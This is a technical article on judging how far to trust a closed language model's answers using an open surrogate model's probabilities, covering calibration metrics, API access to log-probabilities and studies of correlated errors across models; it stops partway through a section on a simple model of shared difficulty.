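# Estimating a closed language model's uncertainty with an open surrogate model

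## What does a surrogate estimate, and why is one needed?

Surrogate confidence estimation is a way of judging how far to trust an answer from a language model whose internals the user cannot inspect. A company offers this model, called the target model, through an application programming interface (API), which takes in a question and returns text. The user runs the same question through a second model with open internals, called the surrogate model, and uses it to compute a probability that the target model's answer is right.

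*Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) starts with a physician who asks a GPT model whether two medications interact. The model gives a confident but wrong answer, and nothing in the API's response indicates the error. The physician also needs a probability that the answer is correct. A clinic could then, for example, have a pharmacist check every answer whose probability is below 0.9. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) lists other uses: a system can decline to answer, seek outside verification or pass the question to a stronger model.

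### What a user can read from a model

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it turns the question and the text so far into lists of numbers called hidden states, then converts the last of these into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can save both the hidden states and the probabilities.

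The token probabilities give the most direct measure of confidence. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, write the probability of a whole answer y to a question x as a product over its tokens:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

On a multiple-choice question, the answer is a single letter, and the probability the model assigns to that letter can serve as its confidence. Confidence is harder to measure for longer answers, because the product of the token probabilities shrinks with every added token and because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Liang and colleagues give the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10", which mean the same thing but split the probability between them.

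Hidden states carry more information than the token probabilities computed from them, but they have to be converted into a confidence score. The usual tool for this is a probe, a small classifier that takes the hidden state as input and outputs the probability that the answer is right. Training a probe requires a set of answers already graded as right or wrong.

Repeated samples need no internals at all. A model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. Self-consistency is the share of those answers that agree. If seven of ten samples call the drug combination dangerous, two call it safe and one recommends a lower dose, the self-consistency of "dangerous" is 0.7. Semantic entropy uses the whole spread. It groups the samples by meaning, commonly by having an auxiliary model check whether each of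 two answers implies the other, and then computes

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of samples in group i. Shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give an entropy of about 0.80, and ten samples with a single meaning give zero. Neither measure can catch a model that makes the same mistake every time. Both are also slow: Hayes and colleagues put the cost of semantic entropy at five to ten times that of a single answer.

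The easiest signal to obtain is verbalized confidence, where a user asks the model to state a number between 0 and 1 along with its answer. Other prompts ask for several candidate answers with a probability for each, or for reasoning first and then a number. Some methods instead convert hedges such as "I am not very sure" into a score. Wang and Zhang caution that, with all these methods, the stated confidence may reflect a communication style learned in training and may be a poor indicator of how reliable the answer is.

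The available signals therefore depend on the level of access to the model. Someone with the weights can use all four. An API that returns token probabilities provides all but the hidden states, and a text-only API provides only repeated samples and stated confidence.

### What the main APIs return in late 2026

Providers have moved back and forth between these levels. When *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) proposed estimating a closed model's confidence from a surrogate, neither GPT-4 nor Claude-v1.3 returned token probabilities. Access later widened for a while, and in July 2025 Google added token probabilities to the Gemini API on its cloud platform, Vertex AI (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). By late 2026, most of the strongest models no longer returned them.

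According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a developer can request the log-probability (the logarithm of the probability) of each token in the answer, up to 20 likely alternatives at each position, and as many as 128 separate answers to one prompt. But support varies by model. According to the September entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra doesn't support log-probabilities or a custom temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is.

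For the rest of the GPT-6 family, access to log-probabilities depends on "reasoning effort", which controls how much hidden intermediate text the model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove the log-probability parameters unless they set the effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. According to OpenAI's reasoning guide, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released on November 17, do not accept it either. If the same rule applies to them, they also return no log-probabilities.

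A user who wants token probabilities from the GPT-6 family has to pick one of three models and switch its reasoning off, so the probabilities describe answers produced without reasoning. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers who switched reasoning off on models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 got log-probabilities, but some requests for several alternatives per token ended in server errors. Users can't use the reasoning text instead, because OpenAI does not return it in readable form.

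Anthropic's compatibility layer accepts requests written for OpenAI's software development kit. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists log-probabilities as "ignored" and gives exactly one as the allowed number of answers per request. On Claude 4.7 and later models, any temperature below 1 causes an error. A user can still collect samples by sending the same question several times at the default temperature, but pays for each call.

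Google's position is documented less formally. In the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, users reported that requests that had worked until that day began failing with a message that the model did not support log-probabilities. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked whether the missing log-probabilities were a bug or a decision, and was told that the feature was working as intended and that 3.X models no longer return them. J_Kvt could still get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. The exchange does not cover Gemini 4.

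Hayes and colleagues point out that closed providers do not expose hidden states. Users of the strongest closed models are left with stated confidence and repeated samples. A surrogate is a third option that gives them both token probabilities and hidden states, but from a different model. Most research on surrogates tests whether these signals provide any information about the target's mistakes.

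### The score

Let x be the question and y the target's answer. Following Shrivastava and colleagues, let R(x, y) equal 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The task is to compute a score C(x, y) between 0 and 1 that is as close as possible to the probability that R(x, y) = 1.

This is different from reconstructing the target's hidden probabilities. Liang and colleagues distinguish uncertainty, which is how widely a model's predictions are spread, from confidence that a particular answer is correct. Only confidence can be checked against a ground truth. Suppose the target gave its wrong answer about the two drugs a probability of 0.99, and a surrogate gives that answer 0.2. The surrogate's estimate is far from the target's probability, but it is useful to the physician because a wrong answer should get low confidence.

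The ground truth depends on a grading rule. Some researchers require an exact match with a reference answer, others accept any answer with the same meaning, and others use a language model as the judge. Liang and colleagues complain that papers often leave the rule implicit and then compare results obtained under different rules. A score that predicts one grader's verdicts well may predict another's less well.

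Some methods produce a score from x alone. We call such a score answer-blind, and a score that also uses y answer-aware. An answer-blind score can reflect how hard the question is, but not how the target answered it. If one closed model tells the physician that the drugs interact and another says they do not, both answers receive the same score, although they cannot both be right.

### Ranking and calibration

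A score can be good in two separate ways. It can rank right answers above wrong ones, which is enough for a clinic that has time to check only the least certain tenth of its answers. It can also be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of answers scored 0.8 are correct. Calibration matters when a decision depends on the value of the score, such as when someone weighs the chance of an error against the cost of a pharmacist's time.

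AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. It is the share of all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct answer has the higher score, with ties counting half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on the proportion of correct answers in the set.

Selective AUC measures how useful the model is if it may stay silent on the questions where its score is low. Let A(c) be the accuracy on the share c of questions with the highest scores. The selective AUC is the average of A(c) as c runs from 0 to 1:

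selective AUC = ∫₀¹ A(c) dc

Random confidence scores give a selective AUC equal to the model's accuracy, so the baseline differs between models. A model's stated confidence is often the same for many different questions, so Shrivastava and colleagues break ties by adding a tiny amount of random noise to each score.

Only one of the two measures depends on accuracy, so they can rank models differently. Suppose models A and B each answer five questions, and A gets four right while B gets two. The table lists each model's answers from the highest score to the lowest and shows how accuracy changes as more answers are included.

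| Answers kept | Model A's next answer | Model A's accuracy so far | Model B's next answer | Model B's accuracy so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 1.00 | right | 1.00 |
| 2 | right | 1.00 | right | 1.00 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.67 | wrong | 0.67 |
| 4 | right | 0.75 | wrong | 0.50 |
| 5 | right | 0.80 | wrong | 0.40 |
| Average (selective AUC) | | 0.84 | | 0.71 |

Model A has the higher selective AUC, but its one wrong answer ranks below two right answers and above the other two, so its AUROC is 2/4 = 0.5, no better than chance. Model B ranks both of its right answers above all three wrong ones, so its AUROC is 1. Selective AUC is misleading as a measure of confidence quality here because model A scores higher only by having more right answers. The same reversal occurs in real data, between GPT-4's stated confidence and Llama 2's token probabilities in the 2023 study by Shrivastava and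 colleagues. Selective AUC is safer for comparing two confidence methods on the same set of target answers, because accuracy is then fixed. It can still rank the methods differently from AUROC, because an error near the top of the ranking lowers almost every term in the average.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures calibration. It sorts answers into bins by score, takes the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

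ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − average score_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N the total. Suppose model B's five scores are 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95. They all fall into one bin, the average score is 0.97, the accuracy is 0.40, and the ECE is 0.57. So the perfect ranking comes with dreadful calibration. The opposite failure is just as easy to produce. If model A attached a score of 0.80 to every answer, its ECE would be zero, and the score would be useless for finding the wrong one. Shrivastava and colleagues give this as their reason for concentrating on the two ranking measures.

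Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. Recalibration uses a small set of graded answers to fit a simple increasing function from raw scores to probabilities. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits a step function. A strictly increasing function preserves the order of the answers, so the AUROC stays the same. Isotonic regression can merge neighboring scores into ties, but neither method can turn a bad ranking into a good one.

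### Five kinds of surrogate signal

Suppose the target answers the physician's question by saying that the drugs do not interact. Given the same question, a surrogate model assigns a probability of 0.7 to "yes, they interact" and 0.3 to "no".

The simplest signal is the surrogate's confidence in its own answer, which is 0.7 in the example. Shrivastava and colleagues use this signal, pairing GPT-4's answer with Llama 2's confidence in its own answer. The signal is answer-blind and needs no graded answers. The result can be odd, since the target's "no" in the example gets a score of 0.7 even though that is the surrogate's confidence in "yes". The method can work only to the extent that questions hard for one model are also hard for the other. A variant samples the surrogate several times and uses its self-consistency or semantic entropy, which is also answer-blind.

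The surrogate gives the target's answer a probability of 0.3. This score is answer-aware, and it too needs no graded answers. When the two models agree, it equals the surrogate's confidence in its own answer, so the two signals differ only when the models disagree. With free-form text, wording and length again affect the score, since the surrogate may give a correct sentence a low probability merely because it would have generated different wording. One way to avoid this is to show the surrogate the question and the answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and use the probability it gives to "yes".

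Agreement is a cruder score: it is 1 if the surrogate's preferred answer matches the target's and 0 if it doesn't. Here the surrogate prefers "yes" and the target prefers "no", so the score is 0. Sampling the surrogate repeatedly and taking the share of samples that match the target's answer gives a finer scale. Agreement depends on the target's answer, needs no graded answers, and works even with a surrogate that returns only text. However, free-form answers require some test of whether two texts mean the same thing.

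A probe on the surrogate's hidden states can be answer-blind or answer-aware. It is answer-blind if the surrogate has read only the question. It is answer-aware if the surrogate's input also includes the target's answer after the question, so that the hidden state reflects both. Training either type of probe requires graded answers.

The remaining option is to fine-tune the surrogate's weights to make it a correctness model, which outputs the probability that an answer is right. Hayes and colleagues built Pinocchio this way, training an answer-aware model on graded responses from several target models.

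| Signal | Score in the example | Answer-blind or answer-aware | Graded answers for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's confidence in its own answer | 0.7 | answer-blind | no |
| Surrogate's probability for the target's answer | 0.3 | answer-aware | no |
| Agreement between the two answers | 0 | answer-aware | no |
| Probe on the surrogate's hidden states | depends on training | either | yes |
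| Surrogate fine-tuned as a correctness model | depends on training | normally answer-aware | yes |

The last column covers only what is needed to produce a score. Turning a score into a probability that a clinic can rely on generally also requires some graded answers, because nothing inherently ties a surrogate's score of 0.7 to how often the target is right. A probe trained on the surrogate's graded answers learns to predict the surrogate's errors, so using it on a closed model assumes that the two models err on the same questions. Grading the target's answers instead removes that assumption, but it requires paying for the target's output and finding a person or automated grader able to mark it.

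## Can an open model's confidence beat what the closed model says about itself?

In November 2023, Shrivastava and colleagues reported that the confidence of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, separated right and wrong answers from GPT-4, Claude-v1.3 and GPT-3.5 better, on average, than the confidence those closed models stated for themselves. Llama 2 did this even though it got only 59% of the test questions right, while GPT-4 got 74%. All of these models are now old, and stated confidence has improved a good deal since. Whether the result still holds depends on why Llama 2's confidence worked better in 2023.

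### The 2023 experiment

The questions came from 12 multiple-choice sets. Four are separate benchmarks: TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions; MedQA, which draws on US medical licensing exams; CommonsenseQA; and OpenbookQA, which tests multi-step reasoning. The other eight are subjects from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and range from professional law and business ethics to abstract algebra and college chemistry. Shrivastava and colleagues sampled 250 questions from each set, or used the whole test set if it had fewer.

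The researchers tried 24 ways of asking a model for its confidence. Some prompts asked for a number on a scale of 0 to 1, 0 to 10 or 0 to 100, and others for a phrase such as "not sure" or "very sure". Some asked for the confidence in a follow-up question, or told the model to reason about its confidence first. Reasoning tended to worsen overconfidence because the models often argued for their wrong answers. Overall, the choice of prompt made little difference. The main results use the single prompt whose performance came closest to that of the best prompt for each model. It asks for an answer and a score between 0 and 1 together, after two dummy questions with scores of 0.4 and 0.7 that show the format. Since the researchers picked this prompt using the same 12 question sets they report results on, the choice slightly favors stated confidence.

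Llama 2 received only the question, not GPT-4's answer, and the probability it gave its own answer served as the confidence in GPT-4's. The main experiments used the base version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, which is not tuned for conversation.

The table gives the averages over the 12 sets.

| Target model | Accuracy | Selective AUC, stated confidence | Selective AUC, Llama 2's confidence | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, Llama 2's confidence |
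|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 58.1% | 59.0% | 71.9% | 0.515 | 0.708 |
| Claude-v1.3 | 65.5% | 73.5% | 76.3% | 0.644 | 0.671 |
| GPT-4 | 73.5% | 80.5% | 82.1% | 0.650 | 0.657 |

Llama 2's confidence gave the higher selective AUC for all three targets. For GPT-4, its AUC was higher on 9 of the 12 sets and lower on TruthfulQA, business ethics and computer security.

The two weaker surrogates also gave selective AUCs comparable to or better than those from the closed models' stated confidence. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 got only 47% of the questions right, and text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model whose API still returned token probabilities, got 57% right. The large Llama 2 was about equally good as a surrogate with or without chat tuning. Stated confidence from another model can also serve as a surrogate signal. GPT-3.5's selective AUC rose by 5.7 points when GPT-4's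 stated confidence replaced its own.

### How much did the surrogate add?

For GPT-4, the surrogate added 1.6 points of selective AUC. To judge that number, it helps to know the range that was available. Random scores would have given 73.5%, GPT-4's accuracy. A perfect ranking puts every right answer first, so a model with accuracy *a* makes no errors until the share of answers kept, c, reaches *a*. After that its accuracy is *a*/c. The average over all shares is

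a + ∫ₐ¹ (a/c) dc = a(1 − ln a)

Applying this formula to GPT-4's accuracy on each set and averaging the results gives about 95%, so the achievable improvement was roughly 21 points. GPT-4's stated confidence gave 7.0 of those points and Llama 2's confidence gave 8.6, both less than half.

The AUROC results are less favorable. GPT-4's average rose from 0.650 to 0.657 (a second table in the paper puts the starting value at 0.646). Shrivastava and colleagues give no error bars, but the gain is almost certainly smaller than the noise. GPT-4 got 94% of the OpenbookQA questions right, leaving only 15 wrong answers for calculating the AUROC on that set, and the usual formula puts its sampling error at about 0.07. Even if the error on each set were only 0.05, the average of 12 sets would have an error of about 0.014, twice the 0.007 gain.

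Selective AUC probably improved more than AUROC because it gives extra weight to the top of the ranking. GPT-4 stated the same high confidence for a large share of its answers, so its most confident answers included a few errors. Llama 2's finer-grained probabilities could move some of those errors down the ranking, even if they ordered the remaining answers no better. On MedQA, for example, the surrogate raised selective AUC slightly, from 0.841 to 0.844, while AUROC fell from 0.716 to 0.666. Selective AUC would matter more to a user who wants a small set of answers that are very likely to be correct, and AUROC to one who has to rank all the answers.

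The gain also depends heavily on the closed model. Llama 2's confidence added 0.19 AUROC for GPT-3.5, 0.03 for Claude-v1.3 and less than 0.01 for GPT-4. GPT-4's stated confidence was better than GPT-3.5's, and Llama 2's confidence was a worse guide to GPT-4's errors than to GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5's stated confidence was barely better than chance, so almost any informative score would have beaten it.

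GPT-4's results on the individual sets follow a similar pattern. Its stated confidence had an AUROC below 0.60 on five sets. Llama 2's confidence did better on all five, by about 0.06 on average, with the largest gains on conceptual physics (from 0.522 to 0.648) and CommonsenseQA (from 0.551 to about 0.65). GPT-4's stated confidence had an AUROC above 0.70 on another five sets, where Llama 2's confidence was worse by about 0.03 on average and by 0.10 on business ethics. Part of this contrast comes from grouping the sets by the AUROC of stated confidence, which is noisy. If stated confidence does badly on a set by chance, a second score will tend to look better there. The comparison across the three target models doesn't have this problem, and its results are similar.

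AUROC fell most on TruthfulQA, from 0.665 to about 0.54, which is close to chance. Llama 2's probabilities predicted its own mistakes on TruthfulQA much better than GPT-4's, with an AUROC of 0.745 for its own answers. Llama 2 got 48% of these questions wrong and GPT-4 only 16%, so GPT-4 correctly answered most of the questions that Llama 2 got wrong.

Calibration got worse on average, with an ECE of 0.164 for GPT-4's stated confidence and 0.242 for the surrogate's score, mainly because Llama 2's confidence was too low for a stronger model's answers. On OpenbookQA the ECE rose from 0.038 to 0.370, which implies that Llama 2's average confidence was around 0.57 on questions that GPT-4 answered with 94% accuracy. On abstract algebra, where GPT-4 was badly overconfident, the surrogate's lower scores reduced the ECE from 0.420 to 0.162. Recalibration could correct much of the surrogate's miscalibration.

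### Why stated confidence was weak

GPT-4's stated confidence took only 8 different values across all 12 sets and was 0.9 on half of the questions. Llama 2's probabilities took 1,456 values. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that models often output round numbers such as 90% and 100% because these are common in the training text.

Such ties limit AUROC. If half of the right answers and half of the wrong answers have a score of 0.9, then a quarter of all right–wrong pairs are ties. Each tie counts as half a correctly ordered pair, so these ties lower the highest possible AUROC from 1 to 0.875. GPT-4's AUROC was 0.650, so its ties at 0.9 explain only part of the shortfall. The rest comes from other ties and from pairs in the wrong order.

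Weaker models were even more repetitive in the confidence they stated. The stated confidence of text-davinci-003 had an AUROC of 0.500 on at least seven of the sets, which is what a model gets when it gives the same number for every question. The researchers tried to get more variety by raising the temperature and by telling the model it was fine to be less sure. Neither change improved selective AUC, because both made the answers less accurate.

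The strongest evidence that stated confidence left out usable information about a model's mistakes comes from models that offered both stated confidence and token probabilities. Llama 2's stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.548 for its own answers, while its token probabilities reached 0.738 on the same questions. For text-davinci-003, the figures were 0.504 and 0.717. The token probabilities did better on every question set. The same may well have been true of GPT-4, but nobody outside OpenAI could check.

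Later work suggests that stated confidence contains information beyond the token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) altered hidden states and blocked the flow of information between positions in the text in three open models (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small 24B) to see which changes affected the stated number. In these models, information about confidence gathers at the answer, is available just after it, and later feeds into the stated number. This information also explains a substantial part of the variation in stated confidence that the token probabilities do not. A good stated confidence could therefore contain information that a surrogate's token probabilities lack, which fits the finding of Shrivastava and colleagues that mixing the two scores worked better than using either alone.

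### How good is stated confidence now?

The largest comparison, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, May 2025), tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question. Each model wrote a short explanation, an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The AUROC of the stated confidence was 0.706 for GPT-4o, 0.748 for GPT-4.1, 0.755 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.790 for Grok-3. Some smaller or older models were close to chance, such as Claude 3 Haiku at 0.525.

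Size explains part of the improvement. Among the open Qwen3 models, which the developer trained in similar ways, AUROC rose from 0.526 for the smallest (0.6 billion parameters) to 0.704 for the 14-billion-parameter model, then leveled off. Training after the initial text-prediction stage also helped. The base version of the 14-billion-parameter model, which lacks that training, reached only 0.624. Switching on reasoning raised the model's AUROC further, from 0.704 to 0.750. Current closed models differ from those of 2023 in the same kinds of ways.

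Tao and colleagues also found that stated confidence now often beats the model's own token probabilities, reversing the 2023 result. It did so for GPT-4.1 (0.748 against 0.684), Grok-3 (0.790 against 0.703) and the largest Llama 3.1 model (0.712 against 0.615). But the two studies measure token probability differently. Shrivastava and colleagues used the probability of the answer alone, while Tao and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities over the whole response, including the explanation, where much of the uncertainty is about wording. So the reversal shows that stated confidence has improved, but not that the probability of the answer letter is no longer useful. The reversal also has exceptions, such as Qwen3-32B with reasoning on, whose token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.791, against 0.733 for its stated confidence.

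For the study's third score, an open model, Llama 4 Maverick, rated how certain each response sounded from hedges such as "probably". This score had the best average over the 80 models, but for the strongest ones it was about as good as the stated number. Both had an AUROC of 0.748 for GPT-4.1. Small models gained more, partly because they often failed to follow the instructions and Maverick gave low scores to malformed responses, many of which were wrong.

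Wang and Zhang also used the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, so their results are easier to compare with those from 2023. On that benchmark, GPT-4's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.665, and GPT-5-mini's had an AUROC of 0.755. Better accuracy cannot explain the improvement, because GPT-5-mini was slightly less accurate than GPT-4 (81% versus 84%). The comparison is still loose, since the two studies used different samples of questions and different prompts.

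The prompt now matters more than it seemed to in 2023. When Wang and Zhang asked GPT-5-mini to spread its confidence over several candidate answers, its AUROC on TruthfulQA rose to 0.817. Averaging over five samples raised it to 0.843. On open-ended questions, asking for a single confidence number gave AUROCs from 0.682 on CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, to 0.831 on HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts.

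Overconfidence persists, especially in smaller models. Qwen3-30B answered 35% of the HotpotQA questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.58, so its average stated confidence must have been about 93%. GPT-5-mini had an ECE of 0.12 on the same benchmark.

Newer closed models do not clearly continue the upward trend. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after they answered questions from nine datasets. GPT-5.4's confidence after answering had an AUROC of 0.61 on factual recall, 0.69 on logic and 0.75 on mathematics. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 0.70, 0.70 and 0.79.

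The figures for factual recall look low compared with the 0.787 that Wang and Zhang report for GPT-5-mini on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Grading may account for some of the difference. Kale counted a factual answer as right only if it matched an accepted answer after normalization, whereas Wang and Zhang had GPT-5.1 judge the answers. Exact matching marks some correct answers wrong because of their wording, which makes a model that is rightly confident in them look overconfident. Kale also included two other factual datasets and asked for confidence in a separate step.

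The timing of the confidence estimate also matters. On mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, when the model gave it before solving the problem, and 0.79 when it gave it afterwards. On logic problems, the AUROC instead fell from 0.77 to 0.70. One experiment in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tests the confidence that models state before attempting coding tasks, with reasoning switched off. Newer and larger models mostly did no better, although successive Claude models improved, and all the models remained overconfident to some degree.

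The next table lists the main figures for confidence that a model states with or after its answer. The tests differ in difficulty and grading, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Model | Test | AUROC of stated confidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 12 multiple-choice sets | 0.515 | Shrivastava and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 12 multiple-choice sets | 0.650 | Shrivastava and colleagues |
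| GPT-4.1 | MMLU-Pro | 0.748 | Tao and colleagues |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | MMLU-Pro | 0.755 | Tao and colleagues |
| GPT-5-mini | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 0.755 (one number); 0.817 (spread over candidates) | Wang and Zhang |
| GPT-5.4 | Factual recall, logic, mathematics | 0.61, 0.69, 0.75 | Kale |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Factual recall, logic, mathematics | 0.70, 0.70, 0.79 | Kale |

### Do recent evaluations include a surrogate?

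None of the three studies behind the newer figures compares a surrogate's probabilities with the closed model's stated confidence. Tao and colleagues compare each model's stated confidence with its own token probabilities. Kale trains probes on the hidden states of five open models, and the best probes beat the models' stated confidence by 0.07 to 0.15 in AUROC after answering. But each probe scores the answers of the same model whose hidden states it uses.

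The evaluation by Wang and Zhang compares 24 methods that need only text from the target, but it does not compare an open model's confidence with the target's own. All 24 rely on the target's output: its stated confidence, its repeated samples, its explanations, or debates between several copies of it. Separate small models help compare the texts but do not answer the questions. The survey part of the paper briefly describes methods that use other models, including one that checks the target's answer against a second model's answer, but the experiments do not include these methods.

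Two other works come closer to the 2023 idea. *ConfTuner* (2025) trains an open model to state its confidence more accurately, then uses it to rate answers from GPT-4o. Unlike Llama 2, whose probabilities were used without training, this surrogate needs training and gives its confidence in words. *Proxy Confidence* (October 2026) does use a second model's log-probabilities without training, but applies them to the actions of closed AI agents. It argues for a surrogate on the grounds that an agent's stated confidence is least reliable exactly when the agent makes a confident error. Checking an action is a different task from checking an exam answer, so its results don't show whether Llama 2's advantage on exam questions would hold against a current closed model.

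### What remains of the 2023 result

A separate, weaker model's confidence can help predict a closed model's mistakes, since Llama 2's average AUROC was well above 0.5 for all three targets. Llama 2's confidence beat the closed model's stated confidence by a large margin for GPT-3.5 and a small one for Claude-v1.3, and roughly tied with it for GPT-4. Since then, stated confidence has often reached an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.80, so a surrogate with an AUROC of 0.657 would do worse than the stated confidence of most of the newer models in the table.

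Surrogates have improved too. Llama 2's probabilities had an AUROC of 0.738 for its own answers and 0.657 for GPT-4's, a drop of about 0.08. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.791 for its own answers on MMLU-Pro. If that fell by the same amount for GPT-4.1's answers, it would be about 0.71, below the 0.748 that GPT-4.1's stated confidence achieved on that test. This is a rough guess, because the drop could be larger or smaller for a different pair of models.

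A surrogate could help more where stated confidence is still weak, as in cheap closed models such as Claude 3 Haiku, and perhaps in GPT-5.4's factual recall, if its score of 0.61 isn't mainly due to strict grading. The 2023 score was also handicapped because it ignored the target's answer, which a surrogate can use. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rise from 0.50 to 0.79 on mathematics suggests that the question alone can leave out a lot of useful information, even when a model is judging a question it will answer itself.

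## Why would one model's uncertainty predict another model's errors?

Llama 2's confidence predicted some of GPT-4's mistakes even though Llama 2 never received GPT-4's answers, so the useful information must have come from the questions. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that largely the same questions are hard for both models. Both models spread their probability over several options on hard questions and concentrate it on a single option on easy ones. A weak model's probabilities can therefore indicate that a question is hard even when the model cannot answer it.

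If this explanation is right, different models should tend to fail on the same questions, and a surrogate should work better the more its failures overlap with the target's.

### Do models fail on the same questions?

Shrivastava and colleagues compared the models' records of right and wrong answers. GPT-4's record correlated at 0.39 with that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and at 0.19 with that of the 13-billion-parameter version, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical records. Given the models' average accuracies, a correlation of 0.39 implies that GPT-4 correctly answered roughly 88% of the questions that the larger Llama 2 got right and 53% of those it got wrong. For the smaller Llama 2, the figures are about 82% and 66%, so its errors are less useful for predicting GPT-4's.

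Neither correlation could have reached 1, because both Llama models made many more errors than GPT-4. If the larger Llama 2 had missed every question that GPT-4 missed, the correlation would have been about 0.72, and the equivalent maximum for the smaller model is about 0.57. Low accuracy therefore explains part of the smaller model's low correlation, but the smaller model also fell further short of its maximum. Shrivastava and colleagues found that, across all the pairs they tested, models with more strongly correlated records generally made better surrogates for each other.

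Later studies measured the overlap for many more models. The simplest measure, how often two models are both right or both wrong, is misleading for accurate models. Two models with 90% accuracy and completely unrelated errors would still match on 82% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency, which removes this chance agreement:

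k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is the probability that two unrelated models with the same accuracies are both right or both wrong. For GPT-4 and the larger Llama 2, the observed agreement comes to about 71% and the expected agreement to 54%, so k is about 0.37.

Goel and colleagues then refined the measure so that it counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the models' probabilities as well as their top choices. They applied it to 130 open models on two sets of hard questions, comparing each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the trend is not just a result of strong models missing only the hard ones.

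Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models both get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong option more often than chance would predict. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies, so choosing a surrogate from a different developer doesn't remove the overlap in errors.

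Newer results also suggest that models make similar errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tests 15 models on legal questions and reports that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is inevitable because a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction, but this applies to people too.

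### Shared difficulty and shared misconceptions

Errors that both models make are useful for estimating the target's uncertainty only when the surrogate is unsure of its own answer. If both models miss a question because neither has the relevant knowledge, the surrogate's probability is spread over several options, and its low confidence is a useful warning. But if both learned the same popular misconception, the surrogate is confident in the wrong answer, which makes the target's wrong answer look reliable.

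The figures from Kim and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how common the second case might be. The estimate assumes that two models that both miss a question either share a misconception and choose the same wrong option, or guess at random among the wrong options. To produce 60% agreement with three wrong options, about 40% of the joint errors would have to come from shared misconceptions. The same calculation gives about 34% for the Hugging Face leaderboard. Both figures are crude because some pairs on these leaderboards are close relatives, which raises average agreement, and because two models can lean toward the same wrong option without being confident in it.

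A wrong option can also attract nearly every model, so agreement on it is weak evidence of a similarity specific to one pair. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore estimates, for each question, how often the wrong answers of all the other models coincide, and compares the pair with that baseline. The cause of the agreement matters little to a user choosing a surrogate, though, because a misconception that all models share is as dangerous as one specific to the pair, and switching surrogates would not expose the shared misconception.

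If the trend that Goel and colleagues found continues, the confidence of stronger open models should track the closed model's difficulties more closely, but these open models may also share more of its misconceptions.

### A simple model of shared difficulty

A small mathematical model shows why a weak surrogate can work at all, and where it should stop working. The numbers are invented for illustration. Each question has a difficulty d, the target has an ability a_T and the surrogate has an ability a_S. The target's chance of being right and the surrogate's confidence are

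P(target right) = s(a_T − d)

surrogate's confidence = s(a_S − d)

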